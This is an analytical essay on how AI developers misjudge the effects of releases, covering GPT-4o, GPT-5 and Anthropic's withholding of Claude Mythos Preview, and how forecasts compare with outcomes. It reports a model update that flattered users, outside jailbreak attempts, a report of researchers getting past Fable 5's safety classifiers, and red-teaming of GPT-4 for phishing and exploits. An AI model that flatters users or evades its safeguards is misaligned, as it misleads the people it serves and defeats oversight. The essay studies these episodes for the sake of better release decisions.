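- In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with other people's. They seemed to like it.
- Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

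OpenAI went with the users and released it, which it now calls "the wrong call".

An A/B test is a poor way to detect harm from flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery does real damage to one user in 1,000. A test on 10,000 people would include about ten such users, and all ten might have clicked thumbs-up because the model was telling them what they wanted to hear. A full release would reach about 500,000 such users, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

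In the 2022 trial of ChatGPT, most testers were indifferent, which made it easy to discount the two who talked to the chatbot all day. In 2025 most users were pleased, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than a few testers' unease. Both times OpenAI paid too much attention to the typical person, which led it to expect too little enthusiasm in 2022 and too little harm in 2025.

The GPT-4o update doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of misjudgment. Flattery isn't a capability, and nobody was misusing the model. OpenAI had misread how the model behaved, and could have discovered this before the release by following up the testers' doubts. It had also misjudged reach, writing that many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", a use it had seen less of even a year earlier and hadn't treated as a main concern. Flattery matters much more in such advice than in help with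 a spreadsheet.

### "I lost my friend overnight"

One lesson OpenAI drew in May 2025 was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Three months later, on 7 August, it released GPT-5 and at the same time retired several older models, including GPT-4o, as Willison (2025) reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*.

OpenAI had reasons to think people would be pleased. Its users had to choose from a confusing menu of models, and before the launch Sam Altman had written, in a post that Willison quotes, "We hate the model picker as much as you do". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath the week after the launch that users had repeatedly asked for the software to choose for them (*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*). OpenAI had kept the old models for subscribers to its $200 plan, whom it expected to care about particular models.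 It assumed that almost everyone else would be happy with a better one, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*.

Platformer called the reaction to GPT-5 the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. "I lost my friend overnight," one person wrote on Reddit. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. IBNS's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025) reports that Altman admitted the company had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of the things they liked in GPT-4o, even if GPT-5 was better in most ways. He also called the sudden removal of models that people relied on in their work "a mistake", in a post quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*.

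It is less clear whether OpenAI knew that people were attached to the model. Platformer reported that the company hadn't considered users' relationships with it. But Altman had posted that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" such attachment for about a year. In remarks quoted by Futurism, he distinguished between people who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT, whom OpenAI had been thinking about, and hundreds of millions of others who had just got used to its supportive manner. The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI knew about a small group with strong feelings and overlooked a very large group with mild ones. This fits fairly well with Turley's statement that the company hadn't realised how many devoted users it had on its cheaper plans.

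OpenAI doesn't seem to have misjudged how much people would use GPT-5. Turley told Heath that usage and growth were "very much in line with our intuitions", and Altman said that API revenue roughly doubled within 48 hours. Turley warned that such figures might not show how the keenest users felt. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) collected 150 posts about the change in Japanese and English. That is enough to study what upset people, but not to estimate how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were upset.

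In April 2025 people complained that ChatGPT was too agreeable, and in August many people, perhaps the same ones, complained that it had become too cold. OpenAI could not have avoided both mistakes by always making ChatGPT warmer or always making it colder.

OpenAI handled the second retirement of GPT-4o differently, giving notice on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again.

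That 0.1% could be as many as 900,000 people, since ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users later that month, though it would be fewer if OpenAI counted only those who used ChatGPT on a given day. The figure also doesn't measure how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if it had been free. Still, OpenAI went ahead after seeing the first protest, so it had probably decided to accept a second one. People can dislike that decision, but it would not be a failed forecast.

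### Smarter models, same users

GPT-5 gave many ordinary users their first experience of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. In his interview with Heath, Turley called this "tremendous" and made another prediction, that it would "show up in our stats".

Some of his colleagues saw little sign of such an effect. In The Information's article *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, an employee said that in earlier years usage had surged every time OpenAI made a big improvement to the model behind ChatGPT. Several employees said that greater intelligence now didn't seem to matter to most users, even though the number of users was still growing.

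This is nearly the opposite of what happened in 2022, when an OpenAI model drew an enormous response because it was easier to use, though it was hardly more capable. Someone who wants a recipe or a polite email gains little from a model that can do a week's research.

The evidence here is thinner than for the GPT-4o episodes. The unnamed employees gave impressions rather than figures, and The Information reported no numerical forecast that they had missed. User numbers also rise and fall for many other reasons. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving some users the older model and comparing how often each group came back.

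### Why two stock-market falls don't count

In January 2025 investors sold technology shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. There is no well-documented statement of how DeepSeek expected investors to react, so their surprise doesn't show that the company misjudged the release.

The same is true of the fall in software shares in early February 2026. Anthropic had released industry-specific plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent that does office work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* that investors panicked that such tools would make ordinary business software obsolete. Software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost $830 billion in market value in a week, according to Reuters figures in ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

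Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) described a smaller fall in software stocks in mid-January, after Anthropic first released Cowork. Anthropic's staff may have expected another fall after that warning, but the warning alone doesn't show that they did.

Even the outcome is hard to interpret, because share prices reflect investors' predictions. The fall showed what investors thought Cowork would do to software companies, not what it had done. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that some of the shares recovered a little after Anthropic formed partnerships with several of the same companies.

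### The releases nobody remembers

The remaining cases look like a pattern, but people picked them out because they were surprising. Hardly anyone writes an oral history of a release that went as planned. The effect of this can be large. Let e be the share of all releases that developers misjudge, m the chance that people remember a misjudged release, and k the chance that they remember one the developer judged correctly. Then

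share of remembered releases that were misjudged = (e × m) / (e × m + (1 − e) × k)

Suppose that people remember 90% of the misjudged releases and 5% of the others (both figures are invented). If developers misjudge one release in ten, the share is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 67%

If developers misjudge half of their releases, about 95% of the releases people remember will be misjudged ones. Among seven remembered releases, we would expect six or seven errors in that case, and roughly five if developers were usually right. A handful of famous cases is too few to show which is true.

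OpenAI's post about flattery offers something closer to a fair sample. According to the post, the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI withdrew one update for flattery, a failure rate of one in five, or one in six if the five didn't include it. This is a far better record than the famous cases would suggest, but it counts only errors bad enough to make OpenAI reverse a release. The sample is also so small that, with one failure in five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%.

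Some releases went much as their developers expected. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019 because it thought the last step of the release would add little danger, and nobody has documented much harm from it since. GPT-5's early usage matched what Turley had in mind. Retiring old models is usually routine too. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and three versions of GPT-5.1 a month later, but GPT-4o was the one people fought to keep. These successes aren't very impressive as forecasts, because none involved a published number that could have turned out wrong.

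The failures have a similar weakness, since much of the evidence about what developers expected comes from afterwards.

| Release or decision | What the developer expected | Evidence from before the outcome? | What it misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Useful scientific drafts and a good-faith audience | Only LeCun's tweet and the warnings | Reaction; also capability, in LeCun's case |
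| LaMDA held back, 2022 | Damage to Google's reputation | Only the decision to limit access | Reach; its fear about reaction went untested |
| Claude held back, 2022 | A race between developers | Only the decision to wait | Possibly nothing, except the cost of waiting |
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Mostly searches | Yes, the launch post | Reach, in the sense of what people used it for |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A subtle change | Only the lack of an announcement | The model's behaviour; reach, in the sense of personal advice |
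| GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o, 2025 | Nearly everyone would welcome it | Yes, Altman's post about the menu | Reaction |
| Reasoning for ordinary ChatGPT users, 2025 | A visible effect on usage | Yes, Turley's interview | Reach, if the employees are right |

This list is selective, so it can't show how often developers are wrong. It does show that the problem isn't peculiar to OpenAI, because Meta and Microsoft also misread their users, and Google probably did. Developers also err in both directions. OpenAI underestimated ChatGPT but overestimated how much people would like GPT-5 as a replacement. Meta expected too friendly a reception for Galactica, and Google may have expected too hostile a reception for LaMDA.

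None of the seven involved a wrong forecast of misuse, apart from LeCun's complaint that people were misusing Galactica for fun. That makes GPT-2 look unusual, at least until Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. But exaggerated fears of misuse are easy to miss, because if a company quietly withholds a model and nobody builds a similar one, no one learns whether the fear was justified.

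Amodei has described the same divide as a developer. He told the journalist Ezra Klein in an interview that progress in the technology can be "eerily" predictable, but that it is very hard to predict what will catch on with the public. He compared it to guessing which musician will reach the top of the charts. Most of the cases above fit his claim, but they probably would even if he were wrong, because cases chosen for surprising public reactions will include many errors about the public. Testing his claim would require a full list of releases, with a forecast for each written beforehand. OpenAI's release notes provide much of the list for ChatGPT, but not the forecasts.

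## Was withholding Claude Mythos Preview a repeat of GPT-2?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company didn't plan to offer it to the public. The similarity to GPT-2 was obvious, especially as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, had signed OpenAI's announcement of that model in 2019.

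Anthropic feared misuse of Claude Mythos Preview, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. But Anthropic had much better evidence that its model was dangerous, and other people could do more useful work while it held the model back than they could during GPT-2's delay. Anthropic also had far more money at stake, which gave sceptics a better reason to suspect its motives.

### What Anthropic found

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Software makers fix vulnerabilities with patches, but they can't patch the ones they don't know about.

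Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was 16 years old, in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering and also wrote many exploits.

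Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and feared some of them would be less careful. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. These were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

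Anthropic also explained what would have to change before a wider release. It wanted everyone to have models of this class eventually, but first it had to build safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards on a less risky model. In February 2019, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" soon came back. It appears in a photo caption in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Anthropic's April announcement did not use the phrase, but this time it was a fair summary of what the company had said.

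### A public version after nine weeks

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, and said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

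Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and didn't find one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made some progress towards one in a short trial.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were good enough to releasing a public version in under three months. One explanation is that the safeguards improved quickly. Anthropic said it doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch. But Anthropic was plainly also in a hurry. It wrote that it had wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if that meant blocking too much.

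The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of the safeguards. Anthropic tested the claims and concluded that weaker models already on sale could do everything the report described, but it still trained a better classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

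The government and Anthropic evidently disagreed about how serious this was. The episode also showed that Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 almost immediately, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2 after publishing its weights.

Anthropic also planned for demand more carefully than OpenAI had with ChatGPT. It wrote in the launch post that it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", and it limited how long subscribers could use the model at no extra cost in case it ran short of computing capacity.

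### How the two decisions compare

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger at the announcement | Sample texts and a list of possible misuses | Thousands of flaws in real software, and many exploits |
| Outside testing | Four research groups, from May 2019 | AISI and the Glasswing partners, by April 2026 |
| Time before a rival matched it | Six months, with public weights | Three weeks on one test, five months at most on a harder one |
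| Defensive work in the meantime | Detectors and surveys of readers | More than 10,000 serious flaws found by late May |
| Time before a public release | Nine months for the full model | Nine weeks, for a similar model with safeguards |
| Commercial position | No product yet | A valuation of $965 billion and plans to sell shares |

Anthropic improved on OpenAI's approach by measuring a capability, where OpenAI had mostly imagined misuse. Anthropic still had to guess whether criminals would use such a model, just as OpenAI had to guess about propagandists, but its guess was easier to defend. A propagandist with a convincing article still needs to find readers, which has usually been the hard part. Someone with a working exploit for a common program already has most of what they need, and there is a large criminal trade in exploits. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps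 $500 billion a year, though it said this was hard to estimate.

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were also easier to check than OpenAI's about GPT-2. Anthropic described some flaws after the software's makers had patched them. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of its description. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

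The dangers Mythos Preview revealed were mostly software flaws, and the companies that could fix them were among its partners. So the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 2019 objection to OpenAI, that nobody could patch the public's exposure to fake text, doesn't apply here. A patch also protects people against attackers who use a different model or no model at all.

The partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). In early June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

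By the earlier test for withholding a model, Mythos Preview probably had a higher chance of serious misuse than GPT-2, and a delay could probably prevent a larger share of the harm. The public also had a much shorter wait. On the evidence available in April 2026, the decision to withhold Mythos Preview seems to me too well supported to call a repeat of GPT-2.

### How large was the jump?

The best review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI judged finding flaws and exploiting them separately, because a model can improve at one without improving much at the other.

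To compare models' ability to build exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into a single index and drew a straight line through the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, meaning its score matched the trend's projection for seven months after its release, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at building exploits.

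It was much less sure about finding flaws, because the best models had already come close to the top scores on the available tests. It looked instead at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations had published. In May the number was 262% above the 2025 level, or about 3.6 times as many. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

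If the organisations spent twice as much on searching as before, each dollar found 1.8 times as many flaws. If they spent four times as much, each dollar found slightly fewer, and the rise owed nothing to a better model. (Both spending figures are invented, because Epoch AI didn't have the real ones.)

Mythos Preview's results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support the less impressive reading. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security startup, also reported that small models with public weights could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so AISLE's result doesn't show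 that the small models would have found those flaws themselves.

Epoch AI thought the model's main advantage in finding flaws might be that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. Fewer false alarms save work because people have to check every report. To find 1,000 real flaws, they must read 5,000 reports if one in five is real, but only 1,250 if four in five are. By May, Anthropic was saying that checking and patching flaws had become slower than finding them.

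AISI's own tests support a similar view. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network. But the simulation had no active defenders, and AISI couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system, as Quinn reported.

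### How soon did rivals catch up?

On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published results for GPT-5.5. The model solved 71.4% of the hardest set of security puzzles, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks, and that AISI took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one company.

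Those scores make the gap look smaller than it was. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that many of the tests were too easy to separate the best models. On newer, harder tests the finished version was well ahead.

That lead didn't last long either. Within five months, a rival's model had roughly twice Mythos Preview's success rate on CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of its attempts, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled on 3 September.

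Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

Anthropic was therefore right that these abilities would spread quickly. But a rival that keeps its weights private can add safeguards, so attackers don't necessarily gain anything when it catches up. They gain much more when somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. AISI found that models with public weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in its 2025 tests, and less in later ones. It warned that these gaps couldn't be used to predict how soon such models would match Mythos Preview.

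### Was Anthropic selling fear?

Sam Altman thought so, and in April he called the restricted release "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb, then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He also suggested that some people use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few.

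The sceptics' case doesn't depend on Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor. Most outsiders couldn't try the model, so they had to rely on the word of a company that was about to sell shares and would benefit if investors thought its product was uniquely powerful. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a researcher who made this complaint and said the announcement "smells overhyped to me". GPT-5.5 then did about as well as Mythos on several tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. Within nine weeks Anthropic was selling a model of the same class to anyone, at less than half the price. Some of the people running Anthropic had also helped to raise the alarm over GPT-2, which turned out to be fairly harmless.

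Some security experts doubted the scale of the threat for a different reason. They argued in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that organisations could largely control it with familiar security measures.

GPT-2 is a good reason to ask Anthropic for evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring the evidence Anthropic gave. Clark came to think that OpenAI had done too few experiments in 2019, whereas Anthropic based its announcement on thousands of flaws in real programs, which software makers could check. AISI and Epoch AI then confirmed much of what Anthropic said about exploits, and Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't "just 'hype'".

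The quiet launch of GPT-5.5 is limited evidence that withholding Mythos Preview was unnecessary. Epoch AI was writing only six weeks after AISI's results, and GPT-5.5 was weaker than the finished Mythos Preview at building exploits.

Altman's joke also had the payment backwards, since Anthropic was offering the $100 million in free use, not charging it. But partners who wanted to continue after their credits ran out would have to pay, so he had a point about where the programme might lead. By December, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, which had been one of the launch partners, was comparing such spending to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", as PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reported.

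OpenAI's own behaviour is perhaps the best argument against Altman's view. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security-focused version of one of its models, only to vetted experts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability*. In September it gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity risk, "Critical", and delayed public access, Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. If OpenAI thought such fears were only marketing, it probably would not have done the same thing five months later, though it may have decided that the marketing worked.

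Reasonable people still disagreed about how much fuss was justified. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the model was about as good as its larger size would lead you to expect, but that even this predictable improvement had taken its hacking skills past the point where they became frightening.

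Anthropic's motives were probably mixed, as OpenAI's seem to have been in 2019. Anthropic gave up nine weeks of public sales of its best model while racing OpenAI to go public, which is some evidence that its fear was sincere. But Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Amodei resisted a government request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He may have thought the safeguards were good enough or wanted the sales.

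### What happened to the flaws

Finding 10,000 flaws helps only if they are fixed, and fixing even most of them may not keep attackers out. If a system has ten serious flaws, each with an independent 90% chance of being patched in time, the chance that all ten are is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, an attacker still has at least one way in. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks Project Glasswing has prevented.

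Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like these became widely available, software makers would probably have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

In November CERT-In, India's computer emergency agency, warned that AI-assisted attackers had triggered unauthorised payments at Indian financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The attackers abused the firms' ordinary business procedures, so a patch wouldn't necessarily stop them. The warning doesn't link them to a model of Mythos Preview's class.

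Attempts to fix software flaws may have caused some of the damage. In mid-November, Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control and Chase bank all suffered serious failures within five days. Sources told the Washington Sun that banks and the National Security Agency had blamed the failures on hurried patches for flaws that AI had found (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). "They're trying to push through a lot of patches all at once," a congressional official said.

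The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the headlines suggested. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) found that it rested on three anonymous sources and conflicted with official accounts. Lichtenberg's *The Trump White House is starting to admit* (2026) reported that Microsoft blamed a bug from July, heavier traffic and reduced capacity; Chase blamed a software bug; and the aviation regulator blamed a flood of data on its network. But a week later Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, publicly attributed recent banking glitches to AI-related security patching (Betz, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, 2026). So hurried patches probably caused some of the banks' trouble, but there is little reason yet to blame them for the grounded flights.

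If Moynihan is right, Anthropic foresaw the rush to patch but not all of its effects. It had planned to recommend better ways of updating software, but in its April announcement it warned about attacks, not about banks breaking their own systems while trying to prevent them.

### What nobody can judge yet

Mythos Preview could do most of what Anthropic said it could, and rivals caught up about as fast as the company feared. Outsiders have largely settled these questions about capability. It is much harder to say whether withholding the model prevented serious harm, because nobody can observe what criminals would have done with an unguarded version in April.

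The lack of major attacks using Mythos Preview doesn't show whether withholding it was justified, since criminals never had open access to it. Attacks using other models show that people want to misuse AI for hacking, but they don't settle the question either, because they could mean that the head start was valuable or that it was too short to matter.

Better evidence would come from how quickly organisations installed the patches. If most had fixed the flaws the partners found before attackers could get a comparable model without safeguards, the nine weeks and the months of restricted access that followed were useful. Otherwise, Anthropic gave defenders a warning they couldn't act on in time.

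## Do developers forecast better than outsiders, and what improves their forecasts?

The heads of AI companies have lately forecast AI's capabilities better than most outsiders. Nobody can say whether they are also better at forecasting how a release will affect the public, because so few people have checked the accuracy of those forecasts.

Some of the best records of outsiders' predictions come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments. In 2022 it gathered 169 people to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers.

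Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the experts had given a 24.6% chance to the results AI achieved on four tests, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given that an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

In the same tournament, the climate experts did worse than the superforecasters, so knowing the subject does not always seem to help. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may simply expect more of the technology they work on, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate,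 and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

### How company leaders compare

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he thinks that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast fairly well.

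Todd was among the forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2025 he joined the institute's monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most people guessed lower, and AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

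AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judged company leaders more harshly than Todd did. By September it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company heads: Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce, all by the end of 2025. The Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions and holds people to their deadlines. It counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a miss, while Todd would count it as a small error, so the two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Five predictions are also far too few to rank anyone.

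The leaders' good record on Todd's count may be partly luck. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. It did, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress now looks like a good forecaster, as the climate experts would have if hydrogen had become cheap.

Revenue allows a rough comparison between insiders and outsiders. OpenAI's forecast of its 2024 revenue, which Kahn reported in January 2023, was too low by a factor of about four over two years, or about two per year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, so their forecast was also too low by a factor of about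 two in a year. On this evidence, OpenAI's access to its own accounts and plans did little to improve its forecast.

### Hardly anyone has scored social effects

Sorting the scored forecasts by subject shows how lopsided the record is.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| Capability: Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
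| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Adoption: work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Social effect: Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% (survey median) | About 0.6% |
| Social effect: GDP and employment by 2026 | No large change (most forecasters) | No large change, by Todd's account |

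The survey's forecasters did well on most of the capability questions, but their forecasts were too low for revenue and about three times too high for public concern. Epoch AI reports that those who guessed highest on public concern expected job losses and safety worries to alarm voters. They understood the technology but overestimated how much other people would think about it, which resembles the mistake Clark thinks OpenAI made with GPT-2. However, the public concern result comes from a single question, and the economic forecast is too vague for anyone to deserve much credit for it.

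Forecasters in the same survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity during 2025, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These weren't forecasts of social harm, because the ratings describe what a model could help someone do, and OpenAI can raise them without anyone having been hurt.

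Later waves of the institute's panel extend somewhat further into social and economic questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers technology companies' valuations and hiring, for example. The questions don't cover the effects of a single release, such as how many people will use it or how many will use it for fraud. There seems to be no published test that scored pre-launch forecasts on such questions from both a developer's staff and a group of outsiders.

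### OpenAI's forecasting exercise for GPT-4

In the months before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried that a release might make rival laboratories race, lower their safety standards and bring dangerous systems sooner. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI recruited outside forecasters to estimate this "acceleration risk". OpenAI chose them for their records in forecasting competitions, so they didn't need to know much about AI.

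OpenAI asked forecasters how changes to GPT-4's launch, such as its timing, publicity or sales method, would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration.

OpenAI warned that the second idea, quiet publicity, may do little, especially when a new capability is easy for people to use. It said it had learned this from "recent deployments." It didn't name ChatGPT, but the description fits, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a low-key preview and millions of users then publicized it. In a separate evaluation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competing products.

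OpenAI published almost nothing that would let anyone check the forecasts. It didn't give probabilities, the wording of the questions, the signs of acceleration, the number of forecasters, how much they disagreed or how large an effect they expected from a delay. It had already spent six months on safety work, and it launched without waiting another six. Readers can't tell whether the forecasters thought the extra delay would have prevented a race or barely slowed one. OpenAI did call its methods experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

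Even with every number published, scoring would be hard, because these were conditional forecasts. The benefit of waiting is a difference between two probabilities:

benefit = P(race, if OpenAI launches in March) − P(race, if it launches in September)

Suppose the forecasters had put the chance of a race at 80% if OpenAI launched in March and 65% if it waited until September, a benefit of 15 percentage points from waiting. OpenAI then launches in March and a race follows. That outcome is some evidence about the 80% forecast, but the 65% forecast can't be tested because the September launch never happened. A company could still learn whether its forecasters are accurate by scoring their forecasts for the dates it chose over many launches.

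Despite its secrecy, the exercise rightly considered what competitors would do. OpenAI's safety review of ChatGPT had left that out, though it covered what the model would write.

### An experiment for each feared misuse

The most practical lesson Clark drew from GPT-2 is that developers should run an experiment for every misuse they claim to fear. OpenAI did this for fake news in 2019, and he thinks the result helped ground the discussion in fact. OpenAI ran no such experiment for impersonation, which made its reasoning harder for others to trust or understand.

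By 2023 OpenAI had moved a long way in this direction. It hired specialists to try particular misuses of GPT-4, and their findings were much firmer grounds for concern than a list of possible misuses. Security experts found that the model could explain some software flaws but was poor at building exploits. Another tester found that it could draft good phishing emails aimed at a company's employees if given background on the target. Others compared it with search engines on questions about weapons and found that it sometimes saved hours of research.

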